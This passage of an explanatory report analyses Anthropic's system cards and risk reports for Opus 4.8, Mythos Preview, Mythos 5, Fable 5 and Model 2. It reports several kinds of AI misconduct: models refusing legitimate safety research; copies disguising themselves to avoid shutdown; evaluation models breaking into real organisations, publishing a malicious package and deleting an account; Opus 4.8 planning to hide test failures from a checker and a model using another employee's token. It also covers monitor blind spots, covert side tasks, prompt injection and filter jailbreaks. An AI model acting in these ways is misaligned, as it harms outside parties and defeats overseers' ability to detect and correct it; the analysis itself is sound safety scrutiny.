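| Refusals of acceptable requests, programming interface | 0.31% | 0.36% | 0.05% |

The hacking scores are for models without safeguards. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce a flaw from a description, Opus 4.8 was less than five percentage points behind Mythos Preview. Turning a flaw into a working attack is much harder, and Mythos Preview produced full Firefox exploits eight times as often as Opus 4.8. The Firefox and ExploitBench results, which both show a large gap, are more relevant because Anthropic had cited the ability to exploit flaws as a reason for withholding Mythos Preview.

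The gap was also closing on Firefox. Opus 4.8's rate of full exploits was about seven times that of Opus 4.7, released six weeks earlier, and Opus 4.8 often reached the intermediate stage without completing an exploit. But it only roughly matched Opus 4.7 on OSS-Fuzz, a test with about 830 starting points in open-source software and no hints about where the flaws are. Opus 4.8 made no progress on 61.5% of targets there, compared with 23.3% for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found a path to a working exploit on 12 targets, and Opus 4.8 found none.

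Safeguards made a bigger difference than the choice of model. With its filters on, Opus 4.8 reproduced 1.0% of the CyberGym flaws and scored zero on Firefox. The case for selling Opus 4.8 therefore depends more on its filters than on its weaker hacking ability relative to Mythos Preview.

### Gaps and changes in the tables

Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on OSS-Fuzz only without safeguards, because the model is not publicly available. This makes sense for measuring capability, but it doesn't show whether the filters that stopped Opus 4.8 would also stop Mythos Preview. If they did, the case for withholding Mythos Preview would be weaker.

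Mythos Preview also has no score for the consumer app, where Anthropic adds standing instructions to every conversation. The harmless-response test covers 16 policy areas in seven languages, and all figures are from before Anthropic applies its filters. Through the programming interface, Opus 4.8 gave a harmful response to about 2.0% of harmful requests and Mythos Preview to about 2.8%. The difference is larger than the margins of error, but Opus 4.8 also refused more requests it should have accepted, so part of its lead may come from greater caution in general.

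An app's standing instructions can affect a model's behavior more than the choice of model does. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm through the programming interface, Opus 4.8 behaved appropriately 58% of the time and Mythos Preview 54%. Each figure has a margin of error of 14 points, so the difference could be due to chance. With the app's instructions, Opus 4.8 behaved appropriately 78% of the time. Anthropic had no equivalent figure for Mythos Preview, so the comparison between the two models leaves out the version of Opus 4.8 that most consumers would use.

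Some figures for Mythos Preview changed between cards. Anthropic took the model's Firefox scores from a newer run and says they differ slightly from those it first published. It also replaced the model that grades harmful responses, and the new grader catches moderate violations that the old one may have passed. Rerunning older models under new conditions is good practice because it keeps the comparisons within one card fair. But readers then can't safely compare scores across cards, and only people with access to Mythos Preview could repeat the new runs.

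### A standard for alignment

When Anthropic launched Opus 4.7, it called the model "largely well-aligned and trustworthy, though not fully ideal in its behavior". In the automated audit, Opus 4.7 improved modestly on Opus 4.6, but Mythos Preview had the lowest rate of misaligned behaviour. Six weeks later, Anthropic found Opus 4.8 much better aligned than Opus 4.7 and broadly level with Mythos Preview.

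Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview on some measures of honesty. In one test, Anthropic gave models the record of a coding session that had gone partly wrong and asked them to summarise the work. Opus 4.8 failed to mention an important problem in 3.7% of cases, compared with 27.6% for Mythos Preview. (Anthropic calls this a fivefold drop, although the percentages differ by a factor of more than seven.) Mythos Preview was the company's best-aligned earlier model, yet it misled the user in more than a quarter of these cases, so a model can improve enough to match it and still be unreliable.

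Outside testers broadly agreed with Anthropic. When the UK AI Security Institute gave an early version of Opus 4.8 records of sabotage already under way, the model continued the sabotage 1% of the time, compared with 7% for Mythos Preview. When the institute and the nonprofit Meridian Labs ran the Petri audit, Opus 4.8 generally scored at least as well as Mythos Preview.

This outside evidence is useful because Mythos Preview was again one of the two investigator models in Anthropic's own audit, so any blind spot it has could affect both sides of the comparison. Mythos Preview also graded 780 records for signs that Opus 4.8 was deliberately underperforming in tests of dangerous capabilities.

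The most worrying trend in Opus 4.8's training was that the model reasoned about how a grader would score it. In roughly 0.1% of training episodes, it considered how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose. Anthropic did not find that this led to worse behaviour overall, but it did find a related case in internal use. A checking model had blocked Opus 4.8 from finishing because some tests were failing. Opus 4.8 found that the checker could read only the last 400 kilobytes of the session, so it planned to stop writing the word "failed" and to produce enough clean output to push the earlier failures out of view.

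Opus 4.8 could also easily tell Anthropic's fully simulated audit sessions from real internal work. It had more trouble distinguishing sessions that continued real coding work on a sandboxed computer. Deception and cooperation with misuse rose modestly when researchers weakened the internal patterns linked to awareness of testing, but self-preservation and power-seeking did not rise. The alignment comparison is therefore probably right about the general direction, but the exact scores are less reliable.

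### The inherited-risk argument

Anthropic gives Opus 4.8 the rating it gave Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7: the risk from misaligned actions is "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". Its reasoning comes down to this:

1. The risk from Mythos Preview is very low.
2. Opus 4.8 is less capable than Mythos Preview, including at acting covertly.
3. Opus 4.8 is no worse aligned.
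4. Therefore Opus 4.8 does not significantly raise the overall risk.

The rating for Mythos Preview is based on a combination of protections that Anthropic rated weak or moderate. If that rating was too low, the ratings for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 are probably too low as well, so the two later cards don't count as independent confirmation. The rise to "low" in Anthropic's September card does not prove that the May rating was wrong, but Anthropic can't detect an error in an earlier rating with an argument that starts from that rating.

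There is good evidence that Opus 4.8 is less capable of acting covertly than Mythos Preview. In a test where models must complete a secret side task while a monitor reads their reasoning, Opus 4.8 mentioned the secret task in its reasoning in about 93% of attempts, compared with about 21% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic also trained Opus 4.8 on examples of successful stealth to check for hidden ability. This training made the model complete the secret task much more often, but the rate at which it did so unnoticed rose only from 1.3% to 2.5%, which was not statistically significant.

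However, a less capable model can be more vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or a file. In one coding test, an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded in 57.5% of scenarios against Opus 4.8, with reasoning on and safeguards off, and in none against Mythos Preview. Safeguards cut the figure for Opus 4.8 to 37.5%. In a browser test, safeguards reversed the order, with attacks succeeding in 3.9% of scenarios for Opus 4.8 and 6.2% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's "very low" risk rating covers misaligned actions by the model itself and not an outsider taking control of it, though a customer could easily assume it covers both.

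The claim that Opus 4.8 is no worse aligned than Mythos Preview has a serious weakness. Anthropic says that the worst behaviour it saw from Opus 4.8 in internal use was less concerning than the worst from Mythos Preview, but it admits that staff had used Opus 4.8 less before release, which may explain some of the difference. This matters because Mythos Preview's worst behaviour was rare and came to light only through wide internal use.

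The other weakness is that a critic could use some of Anthropic's evidence of Opus 4.8's limited capability to argue against its alignment. Anthropic cites the model's false claims about monitoring code changes to show that it is not close to replacing researchers, but these are also false statements to a user about the model's own work. thezvi called behaviour that Anthropic had reported for Opus 4.7 "rather serious alignment failures". Anthropic also writes in the Opus 4.8 card that, as models improve, failures once attributed to a lack of ability are often better seen as alignment failures. If so, each such example that supports the claim that Opus 4.8 is less capable also weakens the claim that it is well aligned.

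Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow unless people use the two models in similar ways. General release changes that.

### What general release adds

Anthropic examined six internal routes to serious harm for Mythos Preview. For Opus 4.7 and 4.8, it added use by other AI developers and use by governments. Anthropic had listed both in an earlier risk report covering Opus 4.6, which was generally available. It left them out for Mythos Preview and restored them with the next public release.

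Claude could undermine other AI developers' research, including their safety work, much as it could undermine Anthropic's. Anthropic considers Opus 4.8 unlikely to have this goal, but bases its view that the model would behave similarly at other companies on "a few very lightweight assessments". It admits that it can monitor other companies' use far less well than its own. It also notes that its terms of service do not permit the riskiest use, which is by other developers of frontier models, though a developer could ignore those terms.

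In governments, a misaligned model could shape the information that reaches decision-makers or exploit weaknesses in critical systems. Anthropic again relies on the model's apparent lack of inclination to do so, on governments' caution in adopting new technology, and on the fact that AI models aren't publicly known for being highly reliable. That reputation will offer less protection as models improve, and each good system card gives officials another reason to trust them. Anthropic also can't rule out that an outside adversary has planted a hidden trigger that would make the model misbehave in government use. It has seen no successful attack of this kind, but it can see little of how governments use its models.

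Anthropic judges how much risk the general release of Opus 4.8 adds by comparing it with Opus 4.7, previously its most capable generally available model, and finds the increase in capability too small to raise the risk significantly. Mythos Preview can't serve as the baseline because it was never generally available. A series of small increases could still add up to a large one, so Anthropic would need to reassess the total increase periodically.

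The number of failures also depends on how much a model is used. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a restricted model fails in 2 of every 100,000 tasks, and that staff and partners give it 1 million tasks a month. It fails 20 times a month. A released model has half the failure rate, 1 in every 100,000 tasks, but customers give it 100 million tasks a month, so it fails 1,000 times a month, fifty times as many as the restricted model.

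Most of those 1,000 failures might be trivial, while one failure inside a laboratory training its next model could do lasting damage. Anthropic's rating concerns rare and severe outcomes, so the number of failures alone can't refute it. But a better-behaved, less capable model can still cause more harm in total, and Anthropic doesn't estimate how heavily AI developers or governments will use Opus 4.8. Neither added route covers ordinary customers, who would account for most of the failures in the example.

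When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July, it kept the argument but changed the reference model to Claude Fable 5, its most capable generally available model, which it had also rated as very low risk. Customers could then at least try both models in the comparison.

### Claude's review of its maker's assessment

The cards for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 each include Claude Mythos Preview's review of the alignment assessment. For the Opus 4.7 review, according to the blog rentierdigital.xyz, Mythos Preview received a near-final draft and access to most of Anthropic's internal Slack channels, where staff had held most of their discussions about Opus 4.7's alignment. It could also have other instances of Claude investigate particular points.

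longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* lists three reservations in that review: time pressure, open questions about evaluation awareness and thinner evidence from internal use. rentierdigital.xyz counts only two. All three reservations apply to the assessment as a whole, and two of them also bear on the inherited-risk argument, which needs good evidence that the new model is no worse aligned.

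The Opus 4.8 card includes the prompt as well as the review. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to compare the draft with internal discussions and to look for material misrepresentations and missing concerns. It also asked for a summary suitable for publication, without competitively sensitive information or details that might help people misuse models. Mythos Preview judged the draft "broadly accurate and candid" and found no false statements and no sign of omissions in bad faith. It had three suggestions:

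- Anthropic concluded that reasoning about graders had not affected outward behaviour. Mythos Preview wanted a clearer admission that no evaluation specifically tests for training-gaming, which means behaving in whatever way earns a high score in training.
- Opus 4.8 sometimes stopped work early and presented this as a matter of principle. There was reported evidence from its internal activity that it was aware of taking a shortcut, and Mythos Preview wanted the card to connect the two findings.
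- It asked the company to confirm that a claim about behaviour late in training came from a check of the released version.

These are good comments. An outside reader could have noticed that there was no test for training-gaming, but only someone with access to internal discussions could know which concerns had worried staff most. Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements of training-gaming, but its summary of key findings still states that the trend did not lead to more unwanted behaviour, without mentioning the missing test. Readers learn about this gap from the review and Anthropic's reply.

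The review is not independent. Anthropic trained the reviewer, wrote its instructions, chose what it could read and decided what to publish. In audits, Anthropic's models also tend to speak more positively of Anthropic than of other frontier developers. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview card, reports that Mythos Preview favoured work by less than 0.2 points on a 10-point scale when told that Claude had produced it. That is reassuring about small grading tasks, but it may not apply to judging whether the model's own developer has been candid.

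Anthropic also found that the reviewer, Mythos Preview, was easy to influence. Unless told to avoid earlier reviews, it found the one it had written for Opus 4.7 and wrote a very similar one for Opus 4.8. Anthropic changed the instructions, since readers would otherwise have mistaken a near-copy for a separate assessment.

For now, the review is best treated as a well-informed internal edit. It can catch claims that contradict what staff wrote to one another, but not problems that nobody at the company noticed or recorded. Anthropic could measure the review's value by planting errors and omissions in drafts and counting how many the reviewer finds. Without that measurement, the statement that the reviewer found nothing false is only weak evidence that the draft contained nothing false.

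## Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, one model in two configurations

On 9 June 2026, two months after withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a stronger model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went on sale to the public with extra filters that block help with the subjects Anthropic considered most dangerous. Claude Mythos 5 has the same weights but lacks those filters, and went to vetted partners, starting with those in Project Glasswing. Anthropic called the model the most capable it had ever trained and rated it modestly better than Mythos Preview at hacking.

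Anthropic had no stronger model than Mythos 5, so it couldn't reuse the ceiling argument from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had to test Mythos 5 directly. In one biology exercise, six teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease beat all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Anthropic still judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for help with novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added the biology filters to Fable 5 for that reason.

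METR gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks to assess automated AI research and could not find an upper limit on the model's ability. METR judged the model to be roughly on trend, based partly on information from Anthropic.

### How the configurations differ

Fable 5's new filters cover hacking, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers, and work on building frontier AI models. For hacking, a first check reads the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which helps decide whether to block the request. If a request is blocked in Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Through the API, a blocked request fails by default, though developers can choose to have another model answer it.

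In its risk analysis, Anthropic therefore treats Fable's behaviour as "a mixture of the behavior of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8". The proportions depend on the customer's work. Someone who uses Fable to draft contracts will almost always get Mythos 5, while a security researcher will often get Opus 4.8.

### Which results carry over

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share the same weights, so Mythos 5's scores show what Fable 5 could do if its filters failed, and what its customers get on subjects the filters leave alone. Hacking is not one of those subjects. Anthropic published no hacking scores for Fable 5 because the filters fired throughout its tests, and it concluded that Fable 5 is about as useful to a hacker as Opus 4.8. On ExploitBench, the filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. How much a user could learn in those 27 turns also matters, and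 the flag rate doesn't measure it.

Propensities also carry over, as long as the new model is the one answering. Anthropic ran nearly all of its alignment assessment on Mythos 5 without filters, and a tendency to cut corners or mislead a user would be the same in Fable. Resistance to prompt injection is one example. Opus 4.8 had done far worse than Mythos Preview in the coding test, and Mythos 5 came in between, with attackers succeeding in 8 of 40 scenarios. Anthropic infers that Fable is its most robust generally available model. That seems right for most work, but a session that falls back to Opus 4.8 presumably loses the advantage. In a browser test without safeguards, Mythos 5 was barely better than Opus 4.8. Attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5, 31.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.9% against Mythos Preview.

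On the filtered subjects, applying Mythos 5's misuse rates to Fable would overstate the danger to the public, and applying Fable's rates to Mythos 5 would understate what a partner could do with it. Anthropic ran about 440 audit sessions per model with the filters on, all of them misuse scenarios. Fable was harder to misuse than Opus 4.8, and more than half of Fable's conversations fell back to Opus. In another test, an automated attacker attempting simple hacking tasks completed 5% of them with Fable, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 73% with Opus 4.7, each with its own safeguards on.

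Anthropic admits that it favoured coverage over precision in Fable's filters to launch sooner. As a result, Fable will refuse some legitimate biology and security work that Mythos 5 would do. On the standard set of harmful requests, though, the filters made almost no difference. Through the API, Fable gave harmless responses 96.94% of the time and Mythos 5 97.09%, a difference within the margin of error. The app's system prompt had a larger effect, raising Fable's rate to 98.51%.

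The gap between the programming interface and the app was largest in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, where Fable behaved appropriately 58% of the time through the interface and 96% in the app. Mythos 5 scored 54%, which Anthropic describes as a regression from Mythos Preview's 70%. But the Opus 4.8 card, published less than two weeks earlier, reported 54% for Mythos Preview, so the regression is uncertain.

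Some of the evidence for Fable's filters comes from Opus 4.8, because most outside attackers worked on a version of that model with very similar filters. In a public competition, they made about 100,000 attempts and broke two of the simpler tasks, but found no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that unlocks most or all hacking tasks. The UK AI Security Institute tested the filters that Fable launched with. Within hours it was getting answers to single questions about hacking, and about two days later it could sometimes get several steps of a longer attack. It had not obtained a complete attack and was still testing when Fable went on sale. Anthropic claims only that it expects the filters to withstand top experts for several days of continuous attack, after which it would have to patch them.

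### Alignment against Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview

Anthropic ran about 2,900 audit sessions per model and concluded that Mythos 5 was roughly level with Opus 4.8, slightly behind Mythos Preview and ahead of its other models. The first four rows below come from the UK AI Security Institute, which tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5 and the released versions of the other two. The remaining rows are Anthropic's results with safeguards off.

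| Measure | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing sabotage of safety research already under way | 14% | 1% | 2% |
| Reasoning that doesn't match actions, when continuing sabotage | 69% | 0% | 68% |
| Partly refusing to help with AI safety research | 7.2% | 15.5% | 14.6% |
| Telling real records from synthetic copies when asked | 84% | 78% | 72% |
| Refusing malicious coding requests | 90.25% | 95.24% | 95.41% |
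| Refusing harmful computer tasks | 85.71% | 81.70% | 93.75% |
| Firefox, full working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% | 70.8% |

Mythos 5 refused legitimate safety research less often, but its willingness to continue sabotage was the worst result. Anthropic played this down because the test starts from actions that the model did not choose, and called the behaviour neither fully novel nor actively dangerous. The institute was more worried because a model can drift into misbehaviour through a small first step or a misunderstanding, and one inclined to carry on would then be harder to stop.

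Monitoring of internal use found Mythos 5 getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of responses, about as often as Mythos Preview. In several cases the model recognised what it was doing. During one audit session, it found another employee's access token, described using it as "ethically questionable" and used it anyway. A faulty internal set-up made copies of the model assigned to separate maths problems share resources. The copies shut one another down and disguised themselves to avoid being shut down. The monitoring found no openly malicious acts, deliberate underperformance or long-term deception.

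Anthropic kept the inherited-risk argument, reasoning that Mythos 5 was only slightly more capable than Mythos Preview and similarly aligned, so the rating stayed at "very low". However, the summary at the front of the card gave the rating as "low". Anthropic published corrections two days after release, mostly to labels, spelling and the description of one filter, but did not correct the summary to "very low" until later. The error matters because "low" is a separate, higher rating that Anthropic deliberately moved to in September.

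Mythos Preview again reviewed and approved the draft assessment. This time it added that staff had expected some of the regressions as likely results of decisions to improve other aspects of the model, and that the card did not explain those decisions. Anthropic published the remark but did not identify the decisions.

### The comparison in later cards

The Opus 5 card of 24 July used Fable 5 as its main reference model but also compared Opus 5 with Mythos 5 on weapons and hacking. Anthropic called Opus 5 its best-aligned model yet on the automated audit, ahead of Mythos 5. Opus 5 was much worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting software flaws. It matched and sometimes slightly beat Mythos 5 on the automated biology tests, so Anthropic relied on other evidence to conclude that Mythos 5 was still stronger in biology. Opus 5 has the same hacking safeguards as Fable 5, except that any customer can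 use Opus 5 to look for flaws in source code.

The September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 kept the two configurations. It also included results on biased reasoning, which Anthropic had not tracked closely until it investigated a series of incidents.

### The evaluation incidents

On 30 July, six days after the Opus 5 card, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The models were doing the kind of hacking exercises that Anthropic regularly runs before a release, in an environment built by an outside partner. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error gave the models access. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without safeguards against hacking.

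- Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's live database. Anthropic believes all fifteen belonged to security companies that deliberately install new packages to check them. The repository removed the package within an hour.
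- Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the exercise's fictional target, which had a nearly identical name. It downloaded user records and deleted an account.
- An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, got into an unrelated organisation's systems. It stopped when it recognised a real company's name.

Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases. In August it found a fourth incident that the search had missed, from January and involving an early version of Opus 4.6. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

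In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed these were part of the simulation. In early September Anthropic withdrew that explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now attributes the incidents to two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a readiness to keep pursuing a task even when that could cause harm. Anthropic is most worried about the Mythos 5 incident and has published its transcript. It has also given METR wide access to investigate all four incidents.

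### What Mythos 5 said and what it did

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. At one point it wrote that a website "smells like the REAL internet" and that attacking the real site would not be acceptable. One step later, it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated. When outside systems installed its package, it treated them as scripted characters in the exercise.

Anthropic took each result Mythos 5 had received during the incident and showed it, without the surrounding context, to a fresh copy of the model. The fresh copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly done so for about 1%. Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the evidence, but interpreted it differently once it had a plan to protect.

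Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. Shortly after the model settled on its plan, up to about 88% of its answers acknowledged that it might be. This fell to about 15% some 180 actions later, and to close to zero by the time the model published the package. The model admitted possible harm about twice as often (27% compared with 13%) when told that its operators would not read the answer. When Anthropic asked why it was continuing despite a chance of harm, the model usually lowered its estimate of that chance. It stopped or scaled back in only 7% of cases.

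In the most informative experiments, researchers altered the transcript and ran the model again from that point. They added signs that the system was real, such as genuine-looking certificates, just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan. The share of runs in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted against outside targets in about 45% of runs, the same as before. If the model had been acting on a sincere belief that it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made it more cautious.

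When researchers added a line stating that the host was on the public internet and was not a replica, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated place to upload it. A reminder about which systems were in scope worked only briefly. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since reading it.

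These results suggest that Mythos 5 did take into account whether its targets were real, but required far more proof to stop than to continue. This is worse than an honest mistake but less serious than knowingly attacking the public. Anthropic found no proof that the model knew its reasoning was dishonest. The company's tools for reading the model's internal activity detected signs of "this is real" in 19% of the steps where the model wrote that the setting was simulated, but these tools can produce false readings. The reruns also have a weakness. Each one started partway through, with the model's earlier choices already in the transcript, which may have encouraged it to continue.

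Opus 4.7 failed differently. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission. In reruns, more evidence that the company was real made no difference, but a banner forbidding access cut the rate at which the model engaged the target from about 69% to 23%, and an explicit instruction from the operator cut it to zero. A developer who fixed only the confusion between real and simulated settings would have missed this fault.

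### What the June assessment had missed

Anthropic had already reported this type of behaviour in the June card, including reckless acts in pursuit of a task, broad interpretations of what the model was allowed to do, and cases where it knew it was overstepping. Anthropic says the incidents were a more severe form of known misalignment rather than a new kind, and that its testing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

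Anthropic's June ranking of the models, which described Mythos 5 as comparable to Opus 4.8 with a somewhat higher rate of reckless acts, looks worse. After the incidents, Anthropic built simulated tests modelled on them. The first was a hacking exercise with no solution within its stated limits. Anthropic counted the runs with at least one severely harmful act, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. In the second, a model doing ordinary coding or data work could finish only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

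| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely harmful act in the hacking exercise | 39% | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Attempt to leave the sandbox | 35% | 59% | 15% | 0% |

On the first test, Mythos 5 was more than twice as likely as Opus 4.8 to do something severely harmful. Anthropic overstates the case when it calls Mythos 5 the worst of its production models across all the replications, since the older Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the sandbox in 70% of runs. None of the production models reproduced a simplified version of the attack that OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face in July. In a separate test of biased reasoning, Mythos 5 did slightly better than Opus 4.8 but clearly worse than Mythos Preview.

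The absolute rates are uncertain for two reasons. The automated investigator was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and whenever a model did something severely harmful in the hacking exercise, it had first concluded, correctly, that at least part of the setting was fake. The differences between models are more reliable than the rates, but they come from tests that Anthropic designed after it knew what Mythos 5 had done.

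Anthropic says it missed the problem because it had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits. The incidents also lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and the company is now adapting its tests to cover tasks that run for thousands of turns. It has made the new scenarios a standard part of testing before release but expects that other gaps remain.

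Monitoring might not have helped either. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 transcript through a monitor that reads both reasoning and actions, and it flagged only about 1% of the actions because it also treated the model's claims about a simulation as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. If the monitoring behind the June card had the same flaw, its failure to find malicious acts was weaker evidence than it appeared.

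Fable 5's hacking filters would have blocked the attack in the incident almost immediately, because the exercise's opening instructions trigger them. Even without those instructions, the filters would have flagged more than 40% of the model's turns, and one flag is enough to end a session. The filters are less likely to fire on everyday software and data work like that in the sandbox test, where a model with the same weights as Fable tried to break out 59% of the time. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has an optional mode with a separate check on risky actions. That check would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, but customers who run Fable in other software may not have a similar check.

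Anthropic has not found a single cause for the biased reasoning, but it has identified one decision that probably made it worse. It trained one version of Mythos 5 on tasks designed to teach limits, including impossible tasks that rewarded only accepting failure. It trained a second version without these tasks and also discouraged it from asking unnecessary questions. Anthropic released the second version, which staff found much more usable. That version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic is now "reasonably confident" that removing the tasks was a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on more of them had an average biased-reasoning score of about 2.8 out of 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

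This may well be one of the decisions that Mythos Preview alluded to in its June review. A customer choosing Fable 5 that month could read that Mythos 5 was slightly weaker than Mythos Preview on alignment, but not that Anthropic had trained a version with a better score and chosen the other version.

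## Model 2, an unreleased model in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

On 14 August 2026, two weeks after disclosing the break-ins by Mythos 5 and other models, Anthropic published its second risk report, which covers its models up to 15 July. One of them, which Anthropic calls Model 2, is more capable than Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company does not plan to release Model 2 but is not slowing development broadly. Anthropic also raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low", and kept it at "low" in the Fable 5.1 card of 1 September.

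### How Model 2 compares with Mythos 5

The report covers two unreleased models. Model 1 is broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and Anthropic does not expect to use it widely even inside the company. Model 2 is for internal use only. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi quotes Anthropic describing it as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". Anthropic considers it noticeably better for internal work, but says the improvement is smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

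Model 2 leads by only 1.5 points on the general capability index that Anthropic used for Opus 4.8, about the same as the gap between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. It did much better on CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the root causes of past problems inside Anthropic that staff have since solved. Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview could already diagnose reliably. Model 2 diagnosed 62.8% of the rest, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%.

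thezvi treats CoBench as a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers, but it covers only part of their job. A researcher also has to choose which questions to study and decide when a result is convincing. The scores are also slightly odd. Mythos 5 did worse than Mythos Preview, although it is the more capable model overall and the choice of problems should have counted against Mythos Preview. A difference of a few points may therefore mean little. Model 2's lead of 12.5 points over Mythos 5 is harder to dismiss, though its lead over Mythos Preview is only 8 points.

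The two measures may not match because Anthropic built Model 2 for research and did not try to give it a wide range of skills. thezvi suspects this and thinks the index understates the model. He suggests Anthropic may be withholding it because it is specialised, because it is dangerous, or because a release would speed up competitors. The public loses little if the model is merely specialised, but if it is dangerous, keeping it internal removes only the risk from outside users and not the risk from its work on Anthropic's own systems.

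Anthropic judged that none of its models could "fully substitute" for its research scientists and engineers, and found that AI was speeding up progress but not yet doubling the pace. It therefore kept its rating for risk from automated research at "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the document, notes that the company was less sure of this than before because models now score too high on its best task-based tests for the tests to distinguish between them. Models can still improve their scores on CoBench, so its results carry more weight than one test's normally would.

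### How Anthropic watches a model only its staff can use

Anthropic first limited Model 2 to a few parts of the company with stronger controls. It now reviews such models before wider internal use, but this review is much shorter than the one before a public release and consists mostly of discussions among key staff. Most or all of the evidence comes from earlier snapshots. thezvi welcomes the review but argues that the main assessment should perhaps happen at this stage, since internal use may be the greatest danger. That argument is especially strong for Model 2, because no public release will follow to prompt a fuller review.

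Anthropic relies on other Claude models to check staff sessions with the model afterwards. A monitor based on Opus 4.6 reads the model's output, including its written reasoning, for most internal users. Another, based on Opus 4.8, also reads the instructions, but only for a quarter of the steps in which a common coding tool might do something with real consequences. Other software filters the alerts, and researchers read about 50 of the most worrying records a week.

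The filtering cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the cases Anthropic measured, it also discarded most of the genuine problems. Repeated misbehaviour should still be detected if the filter discards problems at random, but if it consistently misses one kind, a model could repeat that behaviour for a long time unnoticed. Anthropic admits that a sufficiently aware model could predict some of the gaps in coverage and that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring. When asked to guess the most important weaknesses, neither Model 2 nor Mythos 5 named these. That is mildly reassuring, although a model that planned to use a weakness would have reason not to mention it.

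Anthropic finds that its models, including Model 2, are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. In tests, they are bad at reasoning without writing it down, leaving incriminating facts out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and misbehaving only when it is safe to do so. thezvi thinks the conclusion is probably right for now but trusts the tests less than Anthropic does, because a model with covert capabilities might also recognise that it is being tested. He also rejects Anthropic's argument that it could contain the harm if a model copied itself to an outside computer, and would expect an escape by Model 2 to be "quite bad".

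### What a system card would have added

Model 2 has no system card, only the risk report. The card for Mythos 5 gives an idea of what readers are missing:

- **Hacking:** The card includes detailed scores. The risk report is organised around misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic leaves hacking out of these core threats, which thezvi finds odd.
- **Separate alignment scores:** The card let readers compare Mythos 5 with each earlier model. For risk reports, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lets the company analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping.
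- **Outside tests:** The card includes the UK AI Security Institute's worrying results on sabotage. The RSP calls for outside evaluations of the models in a risk report only "as appropriate".
- **Welfare:** Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 was unusually sceptical of its own accounts of its feelings and repeatedly asked for them to be checked against its internal states. The RSP does not ask for anything similar in a risk report.

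A risk report contains an overall judgement that a system card need not make. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that risk reports assess both total risk and marginal risk, which is the risk a company adds to what other developers already pose. The August report also discloses failures inside Anthropic, including training directly on misaligned behaviour during a production training run and running agents with access to sensitive resources without monitoring or restrictions. thezvi had doubted the value of risk reports but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed so much that it could have withheld. Still, the report gives readers more information about Anthropic's management of Model 2 than about the model's behaviour.

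### Why the misalignment rating rose

Anthropic divides its models' misalignment into three kinds. Some is already known. Some may be unknown and pervasive, affecting the model across a broad range of situations. The rest may be unknown and context-dependent, appearing in situations too narrow for testing to find. For each kind, Anthropic breaks the risk down as follows:

*risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent*

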